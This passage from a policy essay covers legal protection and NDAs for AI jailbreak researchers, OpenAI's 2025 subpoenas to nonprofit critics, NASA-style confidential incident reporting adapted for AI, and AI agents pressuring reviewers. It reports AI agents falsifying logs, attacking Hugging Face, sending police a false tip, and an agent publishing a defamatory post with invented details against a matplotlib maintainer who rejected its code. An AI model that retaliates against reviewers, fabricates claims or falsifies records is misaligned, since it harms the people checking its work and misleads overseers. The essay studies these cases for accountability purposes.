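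Two outside standards could fill some of the gaps. HackerOne (2026) announced one of them, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January. Any company can adopt its authorisation and legal protections. In May, Anthropic had still left the field for it blank on its HackerOne page, and its bounty there excluded jailbreaks. If a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, HackerOne tells both to look to common best practices for security research, which is sensible guidance but doesn't provide anyone to settle the dispute.

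The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as leaving user data alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The promise seems to cover only evaluators who apply for access, so someone who tests first and contacts the developer afterwards may not be protected. In the United States, California's SB 53 adopted several recommendations from a report the state's governor commissioned, including whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but not the report's safe harbor for outside researchers.

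### If attackers claim to be researchers

Criminals may claim to be researchers after their accounts are closed, but this is a weak argument against a promise not to sue. Criminals rarely expect a civil lawsuit from an AI company, the promise does not stop prosecutors, and anyone who uses a jailbreak without reporting it breaks the conditions.

A difficult case is someone who uses a jailbreak to obtain a weapon recipe, then reports the jailbreak to gain legal protection. The company learns of the flaw, but the person still has the recipe. Rules that limit how much a tester may extract would help. In its private bounty, for example, Anthropic gives red-teamers a fixed set of questions to test against, so they have no reason to collect anything else.

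The objection is stronger against a promise to leave accounts open, because someone with a working account can keep getting dangerous answers from the model. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent institutions such as universities could approve researchers in advance. Each institution would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has similarly given researchers access to its social media data through the University of Michigan.

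An institution that is held responsible for misuse will probably turn down the strangest proposals and the least established applicants. A freelance artist like Southen may not belong to any institution. The company could also choose only friendly partners. To reduce this risk, the paper proposed letting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power, help choose the partners.

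Researchers can also register with the company itself. For security work, Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved applicants. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of its three tiers. The usage policy "still applies in full", so approval alone does not permit jailbreaking. Registration also gives the company a list of the people most likely to embarrass it, which may deter anyone who hopes to work there.

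The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking in a month, and 100 of them belong to researchers, who all appeal. One in five of the other 9,900 account holders, or 1,980 people, also appeals, falsely claiming to be a researcher. If reviewers judge 95% of appeals correctly in each group, they would reinstate 95 researchers and 99 people who are not researchers.

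The company could do much better by accepting appeals only from people who had reported a flaw before it suspended them. If 2% of the others had done so, reviewers would wrongly reinstate about 10. But this rule would exclude a researcher whose account was closed halfway through an experiment, before she had reported a flaw. She could avoid this by filing a short plan with an independent body before starting. That would take less work than a full application and would not reveal her name to the company. The company could also keep an account's filters on after reinstating it, so a mistaken reinstatement would do less damage than the objection implies.

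### Paid red-teamers and their silence

A red-teamer can avoid most of these risks by joining a bounty programme. OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 and free access to a model for authorised testing. Both companies require an NDA.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or to describe the safeguards. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If a company took six months to fix a serious flaw, or graded it as trivial, the person who found it could not tell the public. Each company also grades submissions by its own rubric, and has an incentive to grade them low because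 it wants to advertise that its models withstand testing.

These agreements are fairer than the exit papers OpenAI once gave departing staff, because red-teamers know the terms in advance, are paid if they succeed, and can decline to sign. But the effect on outsiders is similar, since when a year passes without public reports of anyone breaking the model, they cannot tell whether nobody did or whether everyone who did had signed an agreement.

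An NDA can also stop a warning from reaching other developers. If the jailbreak in the invented case worked on both companies' models, reporting it to OpenAI under an NDA might prevent the red-teamer from telling Anthropic. She would then lose the chance of a second reward, and Anthropic's model would stay vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position ambiguous, so most people without a lawyer will keep quiet.

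Companies have good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, and to keep some biological details secret permanently. That justifies withholding the exact prompts and the model's answers, but not stopping a red-teamer from saying, after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak in March and the company repaired it in August. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements like this, with exceptions that let red-teamers tell governments and other affected developers.

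They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. It depends on developers choosing to take part, and senders have no guarantee that their accounts will stay open.

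## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, most of which had publicly criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. A subpoena is a binding demand for documents or testimony. In American federal lawsuits, lawyers for either side can issue one without asking a judge first during discovery, when each side collects evidence. They can send it to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, including people who are not part of the dispute, such as critics who have never tested a company's models or signed its contracts.

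### Who received them, and how

The dispute was between OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded the company, later started the rival xAI, and sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign against it (OpenAI, 2025). On 12 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the harassment claim go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to ask who had helped Musk.

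The table draws mainly on Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, and on statements by the people involved.

| Recipient | When and how | Known link to Musk or the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, and its general counsel Nathan Calvin | August; a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project, and its founder Tyler Johnston | 19 August; a process server came to Johnston's home, then email | None |
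| Future of Life Institute, and its president Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By 20 October | OpenAI suspected one |
| San Francisco Foundation | By 20 October | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By 20 October | None |
| Ekō | By 20 October | None |

OpenAI was suspicious of CANI partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder reported that the homeowners were an elderly couple.

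The home visits attracted the most attention. Calvin said the deputy knocked as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often serve papers part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Johnston was in California when a man from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations came to his home in Oklahoma and met his roommate. The subpoenas arrived by email, although Johnston wrote of "a knock at my door in Oklahoma" and Landymore described OpenAI showing up at Johnston's doorstep.

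Visits like these were normal in this lawsuit. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a subpoena on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI. A deputy's visit is therefore weak evidence of intimidation, and what OpenAI asked for is better evidence.

### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published the requests to Encode to show what they were really about, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed all nine. Five concerned dealings with Musk or his associates, and two of these also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI, such as the $97.4 billion offer Musk made in February 2025. The other three went much further:

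- all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law, or its potential impact on OpenAI.

Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The requests do not name these groups, but they would have covered any message to them about SB 53. The SB 53 request mentions Musk, but only as an example of what to include.

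Johnston's subpoena left out SB 53, as Kwon pointed out, but included the demands about funders and governance. OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

### OpenAI's reasons and the groups' replies

Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed Encode because it had entered the lawsuit by choice, had not fully disclosed its funding, and might be working with OpenAI's competitors. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". He said other groups had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised similar questions about money and coordination. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, told reporters that the groups kept dodging questions about who funded them, and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

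Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI the same, and that The Midas Project's tax filing showed income under $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the groups, disputed that the subpoenas were routine. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone outside the case, and Page said that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for doing so. He added that the brief included funding information, and that Ekō, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed one. Page is not neutral, but these points are easy to check. He also suggested that standard legal processes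 did not apply to Encode because it was not a party to the case, which is less convincing because the rules let lawyers subpoena outsiders too.

The subpoenas also drew criticism from within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He warned against actions that "make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

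### What the courts did

Calvin's statement that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI over its conduct in discovery is roughly right, but the judge was considering a different part of the case. In August the court reconsidered letting OpenAI investigate Musk's takeover bid after seeing "the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. OpenAI's lawyers denied that their demands were sprawling and said the relevant requests covered "weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025). In late August the magistrate judge ruled against OpenAI, saying that further discovery on the bid, and on any part Meta or Mark Zuckerberg played in it, would have to wait (Koenig, 2025).

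No published account reports a ruling on the subpoenas served on the nonprofits themselves. Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Encode's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others. Both accounts could be true. On 10 October, only eight days after OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute, Kwon wrote that discovery had closed "and that's that".

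OpenAI pursued Meta much harder. It subpoenaed Meta in June and, after Meta objected in July, asked the court to compel compliance, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. But it had more reason to, because it had already learned that Musk and Zuckerberg had discussed financing the bid.

On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether he was right about the restructuring (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS). The verdict did not settle whether he had paid any of OpenAI's critics. On its page about the dispute, OpenAI still alleges a smear campaign led by Musk and "his intermediaries", but does not name any of the seven nonprofits there.

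### How a lawful demand becomes pressure

Answering a subpoena can be very expensive, even though sending one costs little. Suppose a group the size of The Midas Project has an income of $75,000 and 20,000 messages that might be relevant. Suppose also, with invented prices, that a lawyer charges $600 an hour, and a reviewer charges $150 an hour and reads 60 messages an hour.

| Response | Work | Cost | Share of yearly income |
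|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | 5 lawyer hours | $3,000 | 4% |
| Motion asking a court to cancel the subpoena | 40 lawyer hours | $24,000 | 32% |
| Full search and production | 333 reviewer hours | $50,000 | 67% |

A subpoenaed group faces legal costs even if it has done nothing wrong and has no connection with Musk. Page called this "an effective tax on criticism". Encode avoided most of the cost because lawyers represented it for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Its three full-time staff still had to deal with the demand while trying to get SB 53 passed.

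Exposing sources could do more lasting damage than the fees. The Midas Project had helped write *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report based partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. It had also organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures and held private information about the signatories. Full compliance would have given the conversations and the signatories' information to the company these people were criticising. Many former employees are still bound by confidentiality agreements, so exposed sources could be sued as well as embarrassed. Before talking to a watchdog, a careful source now has to consider whether a one-person nonprofit could afford to keep the conversation confidential.

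Donors face a similar risk. Someone who funds several AI groups may also want to invest in OpenAI or work with it, and could stop funding the group that received a subpoena.

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. A court cannot easily undo that, and he may have less money for lawyers if another company threatens him.

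The subpoenas' effect on speech is less clear. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet for weeks, he says to avoid distracting from SB 53, and went public after the governor signed the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he again accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety plan, this time over a coding model; OpenAI said the safeguards at issue had not been required. Johnston says the pressure did not work on him but might have if he had been a bit less experienced. The published accounts include no example of a source or donor withdrawing, though such people would have little reason to announce it.

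### The defences, and where they stop

The cheapest defence is a written objection, which Encode used. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the recipient of a demand for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days. It then need not produce them unless the other side obtains a court order. Small groups may not know they can object, and a 15-page legal demand looks mandatory.

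A recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The motion normally goes to a court near the recipient, but that court can transfer it. In May 2026, Joseph Guy filed an emergency motion in Virginia against a subpoena in another lawsuit. The Virginia court sent it to California, where a judge denied it, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying Joseph Guy's Motion to Quash Subpoena and for Protective Order* (2026). Johnston might have had to pay for similar litigation in two states.

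Rule 45 also allows cost-shifting, which makes the side that wants the documents pay for producing them. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), a federal appeals court held that $20,000 was a significant expense for a nonprofit outside the case, and that the side demanding the documents had to pay enough of it to make the remainder insignificant. But the court refused to impose penalties for sending the subpoena. The rule would therefore have helped a group that complied under a court order more than one like Encode, whose main expense came from refusing. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

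The Constitution protects a group's donor list and internal strategy from forced disclosure. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the state from forcing a civil rights group to reveal its members, because exposure had led to reprisals against them. Courts have extended this associational privilege to private lawsuits. Under *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a group in California must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining or speaking. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that its request is carefully tailored. OpenAI's demand for every funder would probably have failed this test. Encode's emails to a senator's office would have been less protected, because *Perry* covered private, internal campaign messages.

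A privilege that journalists use might have protected Johnston's sources. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma let a documentary maker claim it for his research into Karen Silkwood, a nuclear worker who had investigated her employer's safety practices. Courts weigh the privilege against the other side's need for the evidence, and it helps only if the group is willing to fight the subpoena.

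Sources can sometimes challenge a subpoena in court themselves, but only if they know about it. In October 2025, an anonymous person asked a judge to block demands that Meta reveal who ran certain Facebook and Instagram accounts, and to stop Meta from handing anything over in the meantime (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion to Quash*, 2025).

Many states also have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are meant to silence speech. In California, someone sued for speaking on a public issue can ask a judge to strike the claim early, and if the judge does, the person who sued must usually pay the legal fees. In 2024 a federal judge relied partly on this law to dismiss a suit by Musk's company X against a nonprofit that had studied hate speech on the platform. But OpenAI had not sued the nonprofits, so there was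 no claim to strike. A company that subpoenas its critics in a lawsuit they aren't part of can burden them with less risk of paying their legal fees than if it sued them.

Legislators could close this gap by making a company pay the legal fees of any outsider who defeats a subpoena aimed at public advocacy. California already requires this in some cases where someone suing in another state tries to identify an anonymous internet speaker.

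### Ordinary discovery or intimidation?

A fair test of a subpoena should cover how strongly the recipient was connected to the case, how closely the requests fitted the legal claim, whether the information was available elsewhere, and what the company did when the recipient objected.

The Future of Life Institute had taken Musk's money in the past, so asking whether he still funded it was ordinary. Encode had at least supported some of his arguments in court. The connection to Musk is very weak for The Midas Project, which had only opposed the same restructuring, and weaker still for the San Francisco Foundation, which had already answered OpenAI. Many people who worried about AI safety or charity law opposed the restructuring for their own reasons. According to Page, all the groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk.

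The questions about Musk's money fitted OpenAI's harassment claim, but the demand for everything on SB 53 did not. Kwon argued that lawyers on both sides expect to start with "all" documents and negotiate down, which is a fair description of litigation between large companies. In U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), for example, Musk's companies sought discovery over OpenAI's objection, and both sides could afford to argue about it. But even a group with one employee has to pay for the negotiation, and by Calvin's account OpenAI never negotiated with Encode after Encode objected.

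OpenAI has a better answer to the objection that it could have asked Musk instead. Musk's side had said it lacked documents about the takeover bid because most of the discussions were oral, so OpenAI had some reason to look elsewhere. That justifies asking the groups about Musk, but not about their other donors or their contacts in the legislature.

The narrow questions about Musk therefore look like ordinary discovery, at least for the groups with a connection to him, but the three open-ended demands do not. It is harder to say whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that it might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This is plausible, but Kwon defended the requests after reading them, so by then they were the company's own position. OpenAI could have first asked each group for a signed statement about any money or instructions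 from Musk, and subpoenaed only those that refused or that it had reason to doubt.

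## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

The former OpenAI staff who spoke to The Midas Project in confidence had to rely on a one-person nonprofit to keep their names out of a lawsuit. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, reduces the risk of exposure by not keeping the pilots' names. The system is 50 years old, and several groups designing incident reporting for AI cite it as a model.

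The system was a response to a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA recounts in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

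### What happens to a pilot's report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can suspend a pilot's certificate, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports over to NASA, because it expected to learn more if it did not know who had written them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. The pilot, or anyone else involved in aviation, describes the event on a form. A separate strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
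2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
3. With any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
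4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and adds selected reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still discover a violation in another way, such as from radar. The pilot then produces the strip, and the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

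- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

The FAA may still record the violation, so a pilot can normally use this waiver only once in five years.

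Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of restricted airspace, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. He flew through a corner of it and reported himself to NASA.

### Protection for people who made the mistake

Whistleblower law would have done little for Accascina. It protects people from punishment for making a report, but not from punishment for their own mistakes that the report reveals. A worker who reports her own mistake even gives her employer some of the evidence it needs to defend firing her.

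The aviation system makes reporting a mistake safer than hiding it. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000, the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the mistake by itself, and it suspends half the pilots it catches. The pilot would then lose $1,000 on average by staying silent and $10,000 by confessing to the FAA. Reporting to NASA costs nothing if the pilot meets the conditions, because NASA does not pass on the pilot's name and the FAA waives the suspension if it finds out anyway.

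Pilots do file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It received about 400 a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and 106,087 in 2023. The total now exceeds 2.3 million. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That is a very good record, though it would not include any breach that went undetected.

It is harder to measure how much safer the reports have made flying. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. It also says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary activity during critical parts of a flight. NASA is judging its own programme, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented, but a warning like the one that never reached the TWA crew is clearly worth having.

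The number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Monthly reports grew about 22-fold between the early days and 2023, but the danger of flying did not grow at that rate. Many people never report, and those who do may be mistaken or may shade their account to reduce the blame. Pilots filed 69% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics only 3%, a gap that probably reflects habits and incentives more than who makes mistakes.

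The reports are also, by design, nearly useless for enforcement. If three pilots independently described the same reckless captain, NASA would delete the captain's name, and the FAA would have to identify the captain some other way. Regulators therefore need other evidence, and in aviation they still have radar, inspections and mandatory reports.

### What AI companies must report

AI law has started with mandatory reports from companies. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay",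 and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These duties can miss serious failures. California's definition mostly requires actual harm, such as death or injury. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Nor do they require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another, and the TWA crew died because that kind of sharing was missing.

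None of these laws gives an engineer anything like the pilot's waiver. The reporting duty and the fines fall on the company, which is free to discipline whoever caused the incident and, unless a whistleblower law applies, whoever wrote a frank account of it. California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from the engineer's managers.

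The federal government has been less consistent. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force may have changed course a month later. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's site, reports that it advised agencies to limit, for 12 months, the liability of companies that report incidents, because the threat of action discouraged them from sharing information. This would protect companies rather than individuals.

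### Confidential schemes proposed for AI

The most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, released for comment in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of an incident, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would also report certain near misses.

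The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example but describes it as a way to analyse flight accidents, although NASA passes accident reports to other agencies with the names attached. SAFE copies the system's confidentiality but not its incentive to report, because SAFE has no formal safe harbor and its members are mostly organisations rather than individuals. Accascina adds that SAFE lacks a neutral public body like NASA, because governments could take part only as observers. Cybersecurity Dive noted as a further problem that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance.

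Some proposals would put a public body in charge of incident reporting. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposed a confidential federal hub where only staff would know a reporter's identity. FAS suggested that Congress create a similar voluntary hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both are closer to the aviation system, but in November 2026 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing as future work. GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses, and trials of safe harbors to encourage early, candid reporting.

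### An AI version, tested on one engineer

An AI incident reporting system could keep NASA's procedure almost unchanged. A public hub with no power to punish would receive reports from individuals, return the identification strip to each reporter, and publish the lessons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that new capabilities can produce kinds of incident that nobody anticipated, so the form should leave plenty of room for free text.

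The waiver needs a bigger change to protect AI engineers. Pilots fear losing a certificate that the FAA controls, but nobody licenses AI engineers, so they mainly fear their employers. The law would have to stop employers from punishing inadvertent mistakes that engineers report within ten days. The confidential system that NASA runs for US railroads is a precedent, because participating railroads agree not to discipline staff for eligible close calls they report.

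Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer sets up a test of an AI agent's hacking skills. He means to let the agent reach only one internal server, but he mistypes a network rule and gives it access to the whole internet. He notices the mistake two days later. By then the agent has searched public websites for answers, but nobody has been harmed.

California law would almost certainly not require the engineer's company to report this. It would count as a "control incident" under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), whose examples include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". However, those practices are voluntary. The engineer could use an anonymous channel inside the company, but if the company identified him, it could still dismiss him for the mistake.

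Under the new scheme he writes to the hub. An analyst calls him and learns that the network software allows all traffic whenever a rule contains a typo, a fault that other developers' systems may share. The hub returns his strip and warns the other developers. Three weeks later his employer finds the mistake in its logs, and he shows it the strip. The company can retrain him and have a colleague check his settings, but it cannot dismiss him or withhold his shares.

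| Variation | Must his company report under SB 53? | Does the scheme protect him? |
|---|---|---|
| He closes the route before the agent uses it | No | Yes, as a near miss |
| The agent searches public websites | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| He opened the route on purpose to save time | Almost certainly not | No |
| The agent disrupts a hospital's computers and patients die | Probably | No, if the scheme copies aviation's accident exception |

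The last row shows a problem with copying aviation too closely. A crashed aircraft is hard to hide, so the FAA loses little by excluding accidents. A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out that controllers can see aircraft without anyone filing a report, whereas the public often learns of AI failures only when companies choose to disclose them. If the hospital can't tell what disrupted its computers, the engineer may be the only person who knows, and the accident exception gives him a reason to keep quiet. An AI scheme should probably pass his name to investigators in such cases but still protect his job if the mistake was honest.

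### Few developers, easily traced

Anonymity works for pilots partly because there are so many of them. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026. If six AI developers each had 15 engineers who set up tests like this one, the hub would protect a group of 90. When the hub's warning about the typing error arrived, the engineer's employer could search its own records for the same error and find him within minutes.

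Removing names from a report is not enough to conceal identities in a small organisation. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs published an account of its agents' attempts to exploit another organisation's website. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that the account mentioned a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Colleagues would immediately recognise the manager from that detail.

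The hub could wait until it had several similar reports before publishing any details, but other developers need to know about the faulty software now. It could also accept reports from the many businesses that use AI agents, which would make it harder for outsiders to guess where a report came from. Neither measure would prevent the engineer's employer from identifying him. The ban on punishing him therefore has to provide much of the protection that pilots get from anonymity, and he would need a quick way to enforce it in court.

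### Confidentiality and public accountability

A confidential report could delay a mandatory one. If the engineer tells only the hub, his company may not discover the incident for weeks, and its legal reporting deadline may not start until it does. Companies can already be slow to discover incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026 and the company didn't notice until late September. The hub could send the company a summary without names within a day and tell anyone whose systems the agent had entered. Doing so would probably identify the engineer, which is another reason to protect his job by law.

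People can also fairly expect to know which company's agent escaped. Under Accascina's rule, reports should be confidential, lessons should be public, and the company involved should not decide alone what is safe to publish. Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. He is probably right about companies, but a waiver could protect an engineer without excusing his employer from a fine or a lawsuit.

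Hoefer warns that a candid report can be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The law could bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using an engineer's report but let them use the company's logs and question its managers, much as the FAA may act on evidence it finds elsewhere. This protection is harder to justify when the logs are missing or an agent has falsified them, as some of OpenAI's agents did. The report might then be the only evidence against the company, and keeping it out of court could let a negligent developer escape liability. The protection still seems worthwhile, because without it the engineer might never have written the report.

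## AI agents that pressure the people checking their work

The engineer in the last example had only his employer to fear. In 2026, AI agents also began to pressure people who checked their work. One agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and another invented several people to push a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Both volunteers maintained open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Their role as maintainers was to decide which changes to accept, not to check an AI company.

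### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers were receiving a surge of poor code written with AI, so they required every contribution to have a human who could show that they understood it. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement that Willison (2026) called "clearly AI generated", and Shambaugh closed the request. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision.

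The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it in the discussion of its code. Shambaugh's first account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the post at length. The post accused him of prejudice and blamed his decision on "insecurity, plain and simple". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him, and it presented some invented details as fact. It later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

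Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners, and he spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone. A reader of his blog objected that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds. That may be true, but a reviewer should be able to apply a project's rule without becoming the subject of an article.

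Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The figure is his impression of comments about himself, and some commenters probably already disliked the rule about human contributors. But the pattern is believable, since reading an accusation takes much less effort than checking it.

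The news site Ars Technica then covered the attack in an article that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. His site blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up plausible quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Shambaugh (2026) saw this as accountability working, because the reporter and the site, unlike the agent, had reputations to protect.

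### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, in a statement quoted in Shambaugh's fourth post and reproduced by the AI Incident Database. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and write a blog about its work. Most of their messages were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology from the operator, beginning with "if".

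OpenClaw agents have a personality file, which the operator can write and the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, not to be an asshole, and not to leak private things. The file contained no jailbreak, and Shambaugh thought its ordinariness was the most remarkable thing about it.

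The human's role remains uncertain because the operator is anonymous and nobody else has the agent's private logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

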